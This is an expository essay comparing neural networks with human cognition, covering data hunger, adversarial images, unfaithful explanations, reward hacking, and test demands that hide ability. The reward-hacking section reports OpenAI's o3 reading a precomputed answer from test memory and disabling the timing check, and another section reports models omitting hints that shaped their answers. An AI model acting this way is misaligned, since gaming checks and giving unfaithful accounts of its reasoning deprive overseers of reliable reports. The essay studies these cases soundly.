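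That estimate counts one image per fixation, or about three a second. At Buckner's rate of 10 to 12 a second, the teenagers' total rises to between two and four billion, and the network's disadvantage shrinks to a factor of two or three, even without counting replay in sleep. Huber and colleagues would object, since they already consider one image per fixation too generous. The size of the gap in vision thus depends heavily on what one counts, much as Buckner said. But his recount does not explain why the smaller networks did worse. Two of them had processed about as many images as a 4-to-6-year-old, on the higher estimates, and were still 15–30% less robust.

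Buckner does not redo the count for Go. Lee Sedol would have had to replay every game of his life 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total, and a player learns less from replaying a game than from playing a new one.

### Whether recounting closes the gap for language

For language, the numbers are much further apart. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that its larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The table compares this with three estimates of how many words people encounter. These come from *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

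| Person | Words met so far | Model's tokens per word the person met | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of three | 30–40 million at most | at least 825,000 | Frank |
| Child of 13 | under 100 million | over 330,000 | *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* |
| College student | about 350 million | about 94,000 | *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* |

A token is often shorter than a word, which lowers these ratios a little. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about three million years to hear 33 trillion words.

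The recount that helps with the toy does not help much here, because a child gets a new view of a toy whenever it turns, while a spoken word is over in a moment and can't be divided into thousands of examples of that word. That leaves only replay, and to catch up with the model, a 13-year-old's brain would have to replay each word more than 330,000 times and learn as much from each replay as from a new word.

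Experiments in training networks repeatedly on the same text suggest that replay is worth far less than this. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used 100 million tokens, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. A single model stops improving after a few passes through so little text, so they saved many successive versions of their model, trained each partly on the previous version's predictions, and combined the predictions of them all. After 960 passes, the combination did as well as an ordinary model would with about 12.9 times as much text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate a saving of about five times from similarly repeating text and combining models. These results support Buckner's guess that gains in efficiency had not levelled off, but a 13-fold saving would close little of a 330,000-fold gap.

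The raw ratios are also unfair to models because a model trained on trillions of tokens learns more than any teenager knows, including many languages, a great deal of law and chemistry, and several programming languages. A fair comparison would hold fixed what the learner has to learn. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* describes a contest to train models on no more than 100 million words, in which the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions. A large part of the 33 trillion tokens therefore goes into something other than basic competence in a language.

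Models trained on what children hear do less well. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts from 20 families with young children, about 2.8 million tokens. One of their models picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did hardly better than guessing on tests of everyday knowledge and of whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of a familiar kind.

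A child who hears "cup" usually also sees a cup, while the model gets only the word, so comparing counts of tokens may mislead, as *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns. So far, adding pictures has not closed the gap. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that visual input has not reliably improved language learning within 100 million words, and can even lower grammar scores. The problem may be how models process images. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes models that learned the names of objects from 2,441 hours of video recorded by 48 children. The models did far better when their visual part had already trained on images from the internet, so the children's video was not enough to teach these models to see well, though such experience evidently was enough for the children.

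Buckner answers the complaint about one-shot learning by arguing that people acquire this ability late. Adults can copy a new character after one look because they have spent years reading and writing other characters. The rival programs that imitate this depend on knowledge that programmers put in by hand, and Buckner doubts that the human genome has room for anything so specific. He concludes that critics cannot count one-shot learning against networks until somebody works out how many examples adults needed to develop the skill.

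Frank has evidence for the first half of this answer. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and say it the next day. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If κ is 1, an hour of listening counts equally at every age, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. For 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, the estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

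Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1, meaning that, unlike the children, they did not get better at learning as they went along, even though they trained on the same kind of speech. Counting the examples differently does not remove this difference. Frank cautions that the finding rests on a statistical fit to parents' reports of which words their children say, and does not show why children speed up. They may be maturing, or using the words they know to work out new ones. Large models do learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, but typically only after training on far more text than any child hears.

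Data hunger is still a fair complaint about language models, and Buckner's answer to it works best for vision. None of this refutes what he wrote, since he excluded language.

### Images that fool networks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network err. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers have also generated "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks classify with high confidence. The same image often fools networks with different designs and training data. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they perform convincingly on ordinary pictures but not on others.

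Buckner first replies that people may see more of what the network detects than critics assume. When Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people rubbish images and a list of labels, people guessed with high accuracy which label a network had given each image. Buckner points out that a network has to choose a label from its list whatever the image is, whereas a person can normally say that it shows nothing in particular. He compares rubbish images to an inkblot, which can look like a duck without anyone thinking it is one. Even children and adult chimpanzees find it difficult to distinguish what something looks like from what it is, and nobody had trained the networks to do so.

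Later work weakened this reply. In 2020 Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments. They found that people agreed with networks much less, and much less consistently, than the original report suggested. The agreement depended on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose, and there was none for some well-known kinds of adversarial image.

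Altered photographs can fool people too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who saw an altered picture for less than a tenth of a second were more likely to mistake, say, a cat for a dog. Buckner called this result controversial, but a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran, Elsayed and colleagues supported a weaker version of it. People compared two altered versions of a picture with no time limit. When asked which looked more like a cat, they chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, although neither looked like one. People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these patterns, but a change that only slightly shifts people's guesses can reverse a network's answer.

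Buckner's boldest reply is that the network's verdict may not be a mistake. He relies on two experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. In the first, they altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, for example a dog as a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. They then trained a new network on only these pictures, and it classified ordinary photographs well. In the second, they edited the training pictures to remove the patterns that make networks vulnerable to such alterations, and the resulting networks did worse on ordinary photographs. The patterns are therefore real clues to what a picture shows, though people miss or ignore them. Buckner suggests that similar clues may have helped AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, to outperform human specialists.

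These experiments refute the idea that networks respond to meaningless noise. The network is still wrong to label the panda a "gibbon", but Buckner can fairly claim that its mistake comes from relying on a clue that usually works.

People and networks tend to rely on different clues. Huber and colleagues showed children pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the 4-to-6-year-olds' answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 88% matched the shape. Networks trained on standard image sets depend much more on texture. The children already resembled adults in preferring shape, so the difference is hard to explain by how much people and networks have seen.

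### Opaque decisions and unreliable explanations

Critics call large networks black boxes because nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading their billions of parameters. Buckner thinks this complaint conflates the question of what caused the network's decision with the question of whether the decision was right and what would justify it. People seem to answer both at once when they explain themselves, because we assume that they can introspect and report what caused their decisions.

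Experiments give reason to doubt this. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to control seizures. Researchers can then show an instruction such as "get up and walk" only to the right half, while the left half produces most speech. The patient gets up and, when asked why, may say something like "I wanted to go into the kitchen to get a Coke", which is plausible but unrelated to the instruction that caused the movement.

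Healthy people do something similar in experiments on "choice blindness". Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Volunteers noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

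Buckner finds the same mismatch in how people judge machines' explanations. Upol Ehsan and colleagues built a program that played the video game Frogger and justified its moves with remarks that human players had made in similar situations. People preferred these remarks to more accurate accounts of how the program had decided. Researchers have also generated the images that most strongly activate single units in a network, and got strange hybrids such as "pig-snails". The same method produces equally odd images for neurons in a living monkey, though critics took the network's images as a sign of alien processing.

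In his 2019 draft, Buckner wrote that once the two questions are separated, people and networks "compare favorably on interpretability". In the published version, he claims only that networks have no fundamental problem with interpretability that human minds do not also have.

Language models allow a closer comparison, because they too can explain themselves in words. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some of which included a hint at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the same year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both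 questions, with a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o mini.

These results fit Buckner's rebuttal well. Like people, language models give fluent reasons that leave out what influenced their answers. For example, one model describes the school method of addition but computes its sums another way. The percentages are not comparable with Johansson's, since failing to mention a hint is different from defending a choice one never made. Rates also vary widely among models, so there is no single machine rate to compare with a human one.

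People's explanations are not always bad either. Buckner grants that people who think aloud while solving a problem give useful information about what they are attending to. Choice blindness experiments involve quick preferences, and the experimenter deceives the volunteer. Researchers can also run a model thousands of times, change one word of the question and examine its internal computations. They cannot do this with a person, so in this respect a network is less opaque. Buckner also allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. For example, a hospital may still want a reliable explanation from a diagnostic program even though doctors confabulate too.

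### Reward hacking

Some networks learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward that their designers define. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for its score. It learned to steer in tight circles and collect the same bonus items over and over, without finishing the race. Another agent, which was supposed to make a simulated cheetah run, learned to make it fall forward and flop along on its back. Critics saw a lack of common sense in such behaviour.

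Buckner added the complaint about reward hacking after his 2019 draft. He replies that people also hack rewards whenever a badly designed environment lets them. In the video game Fallout 4, players get a little experience for each thing they build. Some spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues of a baseball player, until the statues filled a town. Nobody concludes that these players don't understand the game. The designers correct the rewards, often after many attempts. Outside games, people and institutions chase citation counts, university rankings and step counts at the expense of what those numbers are supposed to measure.

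A critic can answer that the two cases are alike only in outward behavior. The Fallout player knows what the game is about and exploits it anyway, whereas the boat agent had no idea there was a race to win. This is a fair point about the boat agent, but it also weakens the critics' complaint, because the score was the only goal anyone had given the agent, so it had no other goal to misunderstand.

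Language models are a better match for the human player. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly cheated on programming tasks. In one task, where it had to write a faster program, it searched the memory of the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed. It returned that answer and disabled the part of the software that measured time properly. When METR asked afterwards whether this was what the user had wanted, the model's answer was no in all ten attempts.

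It is hard to argue that o3 cannot tell the reward from the task, because it can state the difference when asked. A correct statement afterwards does not prove that o3 took the user's wishes into account while it was working, just as a person's explanation may not match the cause of their action. But the more natural criticism of o3 is that it did not do as it was told, and people criticize one another for that too.

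METR's figures also support Buckner's emphasis on the environment. The model cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of tasks and in under 1% on another, probably, METR thought, because in the first set it could see how the software would score it. Testing whether people are as prone to cheating would require giving human programmers the same tasks, incentives and view of the scoring software.

### How far "people do it too" can go

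Buckner concedes that rebutting four arguments for a difference between networks and people does not show that they are alike. He leaves open three other possible differences: whether networks can combine ideas in new ways on the fly, transfer what they learn to very different tasks, and tell causes from correlations. Someone could accept all four rebuttals and still think that networks fail at one of these.

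His conclusion nevertheless makes the stronger claim that unbiased assessments "would score humans similarly to DNNs [deep neural networks] along all four criteria." An example of human failure can't establish this, because scores depend on how often and how badly humans and networks fail. People misread altered photographs slightly more often than chance, while a network can go from labeling a photograph "panda" to labeling it "gibbon" with near-certainty. That difference would matter to a car company choosing a vision system.

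The objection has less force when the question is whether an ability is present. A short-sighted person misreads far more road signs than someone with good eyesight, but both can read. If critics infer from the mere existence of adversarial examples that networks have learned no categories, one clear human counterpart is enough to refute the inference, however rare it is. Critics who argue from the error rate have to say what rate would be too high, and why. They could also argue from the kind of error. Networks' tendency to classify images by texture rather than shape is better evidence that they process images differently from people than any count of their mistakes.

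### "Real" and "genuine"

Buckner also warns against granting that a machine does something like learning or reasoning but denying that it is "real" or "genuine". He regards these words as honorifics that sound scientific but have no fixed content. His example is Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that neural networks do not really learn. They hold that a real learner must be able to use formal definitions to prove what it has learned, as a mathematics student proves a theorem. By this standard, children do not really learn to walk, talk or recognize objects.

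He thinks the habit does practical harm. It leads researchers back to building systems around explicit, human-style justifications, an approach that produced programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not play another game without complete reprogramming. It also settles by definition questions that should be investigated. Studies have found, for instance, that mathematics students rely on perception and pattern-matching more than one would expect, so even the favoured example of real learning may not meet the standard. And whenever a machine passes a test, the critic can tighten the meaning of "real" until few people would pass either.

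Sometimes, though, the word "really" marks a difference that matters. Anyone who says that a giant table of sums does not really add is predicting that it will fail on new sums. Critics can justify using the word if they can state a prediction of this kind. Bringsjord's standard does imply that a network that recognizes cats will be unable to prove anything about them, but the same is true of a three-year-old.

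## Failures that come from something other than missing ability

An evaluator who uses a fair standard can still misjudge a machine that fails to meet it. The failure may come from an auxiliary factor, which is something that affects performance but is not part of the competence being tested.

Millière and Rathkopf first described auxiliary oversight as assuming that failure always shows that the tested competence is missing. The published version of their paper describes it as overlooking the possibility that an auxiliary factor caused the failure. This description fits more people, because few would say that failure always proves inability, but many infer inability from a particular failure without checking for other causes. The published version also replaces "ideal conditions" with "fair testing conditions" in its definition of competence. Under fair conditions, the mechanisms behind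 a competence can work without impediment. The new wording rules out conditions that merely let a system succeed by luck, such as a test whose correct answers all happen to be common words.

### Unwilling animals, bilingual children and mental arithmetic

Sometimes a test subject has an ability but lacks something it needs to show it. In the mirror test for self-recognition, experimenters mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it tries to remove the mark. An animal that recognizes itself may leave the mark alone because it doesn't care about it. Here the missing enabler, as Millière and Rathkopf call it, is motivation. A competing process can also interfere, as when a bilingual child does badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other come to mind. Or the test may allow too little processing, as when a student who needs pen and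 paper to do a sum has to do it without them.

One objection to applying this idea to language models is that it treats them as people. A person's memory, attention and nerves are separate enough that one can interfere with another, while a language model presumably has no such faculties. Millière and Rathkopf reply that any explanation of a mechanism picks out a few causes and assumes that the rest stay steady. An explanation of how a pocket calculator adds, for example, leaves out the battery, and a flat battery doesn't show that the adding circuit is faulty. The idea can therefore apply to a system without human-like faculties, as long as there is some way to separate the causes that make up an ability from the others, which can be hard in practice.

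Millière and Rathkopf discuss how a language model that has an ability can still fail a test of it because of extra demands in the test, limits on computation while the model answers, or interference between processes inside the network. They trace many faulty comparisons between models and people to experimenters who gave the models less help or included steps that are trivial only for people.

### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

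English speakers prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". A researcher can test whether a language model follows the same rule by asking it to reply "1" or "2" to say which sentence is better, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences.

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both sentences begin with "every child", so that part cancels out. Suppose that after "every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.05%, and then gives "studied" 1% after either word. The first ending has a probability of 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, and the second 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005. The grammatical sentence is 80 times as probable, so the model passes.

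The same model may fail when someone asks it which of two sentences is well formed. To answer, it has to interpret the question, compare the sentences it has already read, and give the result as a digit. Millière and Rathkopf call this extra work an auxiliary task demand, because judging sentences on request is a different ability from following the rule. Children can also recognize a well-formed sentence without being able to state the rule behind it.

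In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested six models, including versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in two ways. They prompted the models with questions about language, phrased in three different ways, and they directly measured the probabilities the models assigned to words. Measuring probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than prompting. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the linguistic rule being tested.

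In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and the developmental psychologist Michael Frank then asked whether extra demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. Extra demands seem to have this effect in children. Infants of six to nine months, for example, will look at an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name. The 13 models Hu and Frank tested had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, or numerical settings, and no training in following instructions. The researchers measured each ability with two tests, one of which made more demands than the other.

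| Ability | Test with more demands | Test with fewer demands |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the digits that complete a pattern | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the probability of the word that comes next |
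| Judging grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

For the tests they could mark right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two versions in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If a small model gets 80% right on the easier version and 50% on the more demanding one, the gap is ln(80/20) − ln(50/50), or about 1.39. A large model that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of ln(95/5) − ln(90/10), or about 0.75. Log odds suit this purpose because they give more weight to a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, than to a rise from 50% to 55%, which removes a tenth of them.

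Larger models showed a smaller gap between the more and less demanding versions of tests of analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, less convincingly, grammar judgment (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, it showed the ability earlier on the less demanding version. The point at which an ability seems to "emerge", either in training or as models grow, therefore depends on the test.

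For reflective reasoning, the effect of model size was not significant. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, even when they only had to choose between two options. This suggests that reducing a test's demands doesn't eliminate every failure.

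The study has weaknesses. The gap hardly changed with model size in the Pythia family, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. Each question had only one wording. Choosing an answer also may not always be less demanding than producing one. Hu and Frank mention a study by Peter West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at choosing them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately confusing.

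A critic can also object that researchers can't measure sentence probabilities directly in people, so models get credit on a test that people never take. This matters if the claim is that a model judges sentences as people do, but less if the claim is only that it has learned a rule, since researchers also infer what infants know indirectly, from where they look.

All these models are now old. Hu and Frank's trend suggests that today's much larger models, which also have extensive training in following instructions, should have little difficulty with a plain question about grammar. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and they did not claim that the trend continues beyond that. Recent studies describe the same problem in other forms:

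- Researchers had taken GPT-3.5's falling scores on n-back tasks, in which it must say whether the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier, as evidence of a limited working memory. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that low scores might instead mean that a model has not understood the task.
- Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that developers increasingly use knowledge of how others will test a model when they train it. This is not cheating, since the model need not see the test questions, but it distorts comparisons. An older model may do worse partly because it has had less practice with that kind of task.

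Small models sometimes lack the ability itself, and then no change to the test would reveal it. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports on a study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, which found that some small models can't reliably learn rare tasks even after extremely long training.

### Forty practice sentences for people, none for the model

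Even when a model and a person do the same task, the experimenter may prepare them differently. The best-documented case concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", where one subject-verb pair ("man" and "holds") is nested inside another ("keys" and "are"). After reading as far as "cabinets", a model must give "holds" a higher probability than "hold", although two of the three nouns so far are plural.

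In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested several language models, the largest of which was GPT-2 XL. The models made almost no errors on the verb in the nested clause when it directly followed its subject, as in "the man holds". When the researchers inserted three words between the subject and verb, such as "near the cabinet", the English models did worse than chance in the hardest condition, where a singular subject stands between two plural nouns. The researchers concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was more brittle than humans'.

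Their human results came from an earlier experiment, which *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes. Sixty-one Italian psychology students looked for errors in sentences that appeared one word at a time. They received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. The models received only the beginning of a sentence.

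In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) repeated the test with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With no example sentences, it chose the wrong verb in the hardest condition 91.8% of the time. Lampinen then put two correct sentences before each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". Both were simpler than the item and used different vocabulary. The error rate fell to 19.2%, and with eight sentences it fell to 15.8%. A model a tenth of the size had an error rate of 24.6% with two sentences and 21.6% with eight.

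Chinchilla is larger than the models that Lakretz and colleagues tested, but size can't explain the improvement, because the same model failed without the examples. When Lampinen added another level of nesting to the hardest sentences, Chinchilla's error rate rose to 38.7%, which was still lower than the students' rate on the easier sentences.

Lampinen argues that language models learn from all kinds of internet text, including jokes and hurried forum posts, so the most likely next word is not always the grammatical one. He searched Chinchilla's web training text for sentences with a similar pattern and read 50 of the 181 he found. Of the 43 that were actually nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. The examples in the prompt indicate that careful prose will follow. Lampinen compares testing a model without these examples to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

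The examples might instead teach the model how nested sentences work. Lampinen tested this with eight examples that had no nesting. Chinchilla did somewhat worse than with nested examples, but still much better than the students, so most of the benefit seems to come from setting the context. The choice of examples also mattered. When a random selection contained too much of one pattern of singular and plural nouns, errors rose, in some conditions to about the human level.

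Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that they were not clearly better than chance the first time they met the hardest type of sentence after their practice. They seemed to improve with repetition, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.063), because only 55 students finished and each saw this type five times. The comparison is still not exact, because the students read Italian while the model read English, and the students, unlike the model, could wait until the end of the sentence before deciding.

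These experiments undermine the claim that people handle such sentences better than language models, but they do not show that a few examples will make up for every difference. Lampinen mentions a later study by Kanishka Misra and colleagues that tested whether models infer a thing's properties from its category. Examples in the prompt helped, but the models were still less reliable than people when the question contained distracting information. The software used to test a model can also affect its score, as it does on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

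### Why a single pass is sometimes too short

A test can also give a model too little room to work through the task. For example, a ball is under cup 1 in a row of five, and the cups are swapped in this order: 1 with 3, 3 with 5, 2 with 5, 1 with 4. Each step depends on the one before, so a person finds the ball by following it from position 1 to 3, then to 5, then to 2, where it stays after the last swap.

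A language model that must answer at once has a single forward pass. Each layer can combine information from anywhere in the text, but it can build only on what earlier layers have computed. The number of layers is fixed, however long the list of swaps. A model could save layers by merging the swaps in pairs, then merging the results, and so on. A thousand swaps would then take about ten rounds and a million about twenty. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows how a transformer can answer a family of reasoning questions using a number of layers that also grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer this family of questions unless it can write out intermediate steps. A deep model may therefore solve a short problem at once and fail at a longer one of the same kind.

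*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the limit precise by comparing transformers to circuits of simple logic gates. Without written steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, though the circuits may have very many gates working in parallel. With *T* written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, because each written token can store one intermediate result for later steps to use. In experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as combining a series of rearrangements, which the cup problem requires.

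Transformers become more powerful when they can take more steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps can grow polynomially with the problem's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the number of steps, they can imitate any computer program by recording the state of the computation in the written tokens. It also notes that mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that P is larger than TC⁰.

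These theorems are about what a transformer could do with the right settings, not which settings a particular model has learned. They show that a model's failure to answer such a problem at once is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. To show that a model has the ability, someone has to test whether it succeeds when given more room to work before answering.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, varied how long a model reasoned while keeping its settings the same. They had trained the model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. To shorten its reasoning they cut it off, and to lengthen it they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the extra reasoning raised its score from 50% to 57%. Because the settings stayed the same, the difference came only from the amount of computation.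 This demonstrates the method cleanly, but that year's AIME had just 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about two problems and is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

Developers now build this choice into their products. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes EXAONE 4.0, a family of models from the Korean company LG that can either chat or reason explicitly before answering. A low score for such a model is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports which mode the model was in.

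Written reasoning arguably adds a demand of its own, because the model must put its intermediate steps into words. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues avoided this with a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, refining its internal state each time without writing anything. The model did much better on reasoning tests with more repetitions.

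Millière and Rathkopf tried this model on a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model gave "jars" the higher probability as the thing that was too big, but with more it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". They conclude that the model had the ability from the start but needed more computation to use it. A single sentence with two possible answers can't establish that, because guessing would be right half the time. The evidence has to come from the gains on whole tests. Geiping and colleagues had trained only one large model of this kind and called it a proof of concept.

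*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) presents another design in which the user can increase the number of internal repetitions without adding parameters or lengthening the answer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that repeated layers can carry out any fixed computation that written steps can, in the same number of rounds, and that they can do strictly more when there are few rounds. In the cup problem, one internal round could merge many pairs of swaps, while one written step adds only one token. An evaluator who sees only the answer therefore can't tell from its length how much computation the model had.

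### How memorized answers can hide a general method

Even with a suitable test and enough computation, one process inside a network can mask the effect of another. The clearest example comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. Clocks work this way, with *p* = 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

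Adding hours on a clock means rotating the hour hand. Each hour is a twelfth of a full circle, or 30 degrees. At nine o'clock the hour hand is at 270 degrees, and five more hours turn it by 150 degrees, to 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the internal computations of trained networks and found that they do something similar. A network has no clock hand, but it can represent each number by the sine and cosine of an angle. It can then find the sine and cosine of the combined angle with two identities from school trigonometry:

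- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 + 5, x is 270 degrees and y is 150 degrees. The cosine of x is 0 and its sine is −1, while the cosine of y is about −0.87 and its sine is 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the result is again two o'clock.

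To choose an answer, the network can then score each candidate by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the combined angle. The score is largest, at 1, when the two angles match. But neighbouring numbers score nearly as well, so the network repeats the computation at several speeds of rotation and adds the scores. The table shows this for 9 + 5 at two speeds. Each hour turns the hand by 30 degrees at the first speed and 150 degrees at the second.

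| Candidate answer | Score at 30 degrees an hour | Score at 150 degrees an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the slower speed alone, the correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than 3. With both speeds, it scores one point higher than the next-best answers. This method works for any pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

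Yet such a network fails on new pairs for much of its training, long after it has learned to answer the training examples correctly, and then improves quite suddenly. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing inside the network before the sudden improvement, although an observer judging only by the answers would say that the network memorized at first and discovered the method at the end. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorization, the formation of the circuit that carries out the general method, and a cleanup in which the network loses its memorized answers.

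The memorized answers do harm because the network adds up the scores from all its parts. Suppose the rotation circuit produces the totals in the table, and 9 + 5 was not in the training examples. The memorizing part has no stored answer for this pair but still produces scores, perhaps 3 points for the answer 7 and none for the others. The network then answers 7, because the correct answer has only 2 points. If the memorizing part shrinks to a third of its strength, 7 gets only 1 point and the network answers correctly, although the rotation circuit has not changed. These scores are invented, but they show how a network can contain a working method and still give wrong answers.

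*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues for why the memorized answers disappear. They propose that under weight decay, a training rule that pushes a network's settings towards zero, the general circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one because it is more efficient. The explanation correctly predicted that some networks would also move from the general method back to memorized answers.

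Interference between circuits can continue after training ends. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that fully trained networks can contain several circuits for modular addition at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite this finding and suggest that a cruder circuit might interfere with a better one. For example, a circuit might add two numbers by finding the point halfway between them on a clock face and doubling its angle. For 9 and 5, the halfway point lies in the direction of 7, and doubling gives 14, or two o'clock. But 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the clock, which has no angle to double.

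A sceptic can reply that if other processes drown out a method so easily, it is a fragile competence at best. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can separate the general circuit from whatever interferes with it and show that it works. This is convincing for a network near the end of the plateau, when the circuit is nearly complete, but less so for one near the beginning. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuit as strengthening gradually, so an early failure may partly reflect a method that is still too weak.

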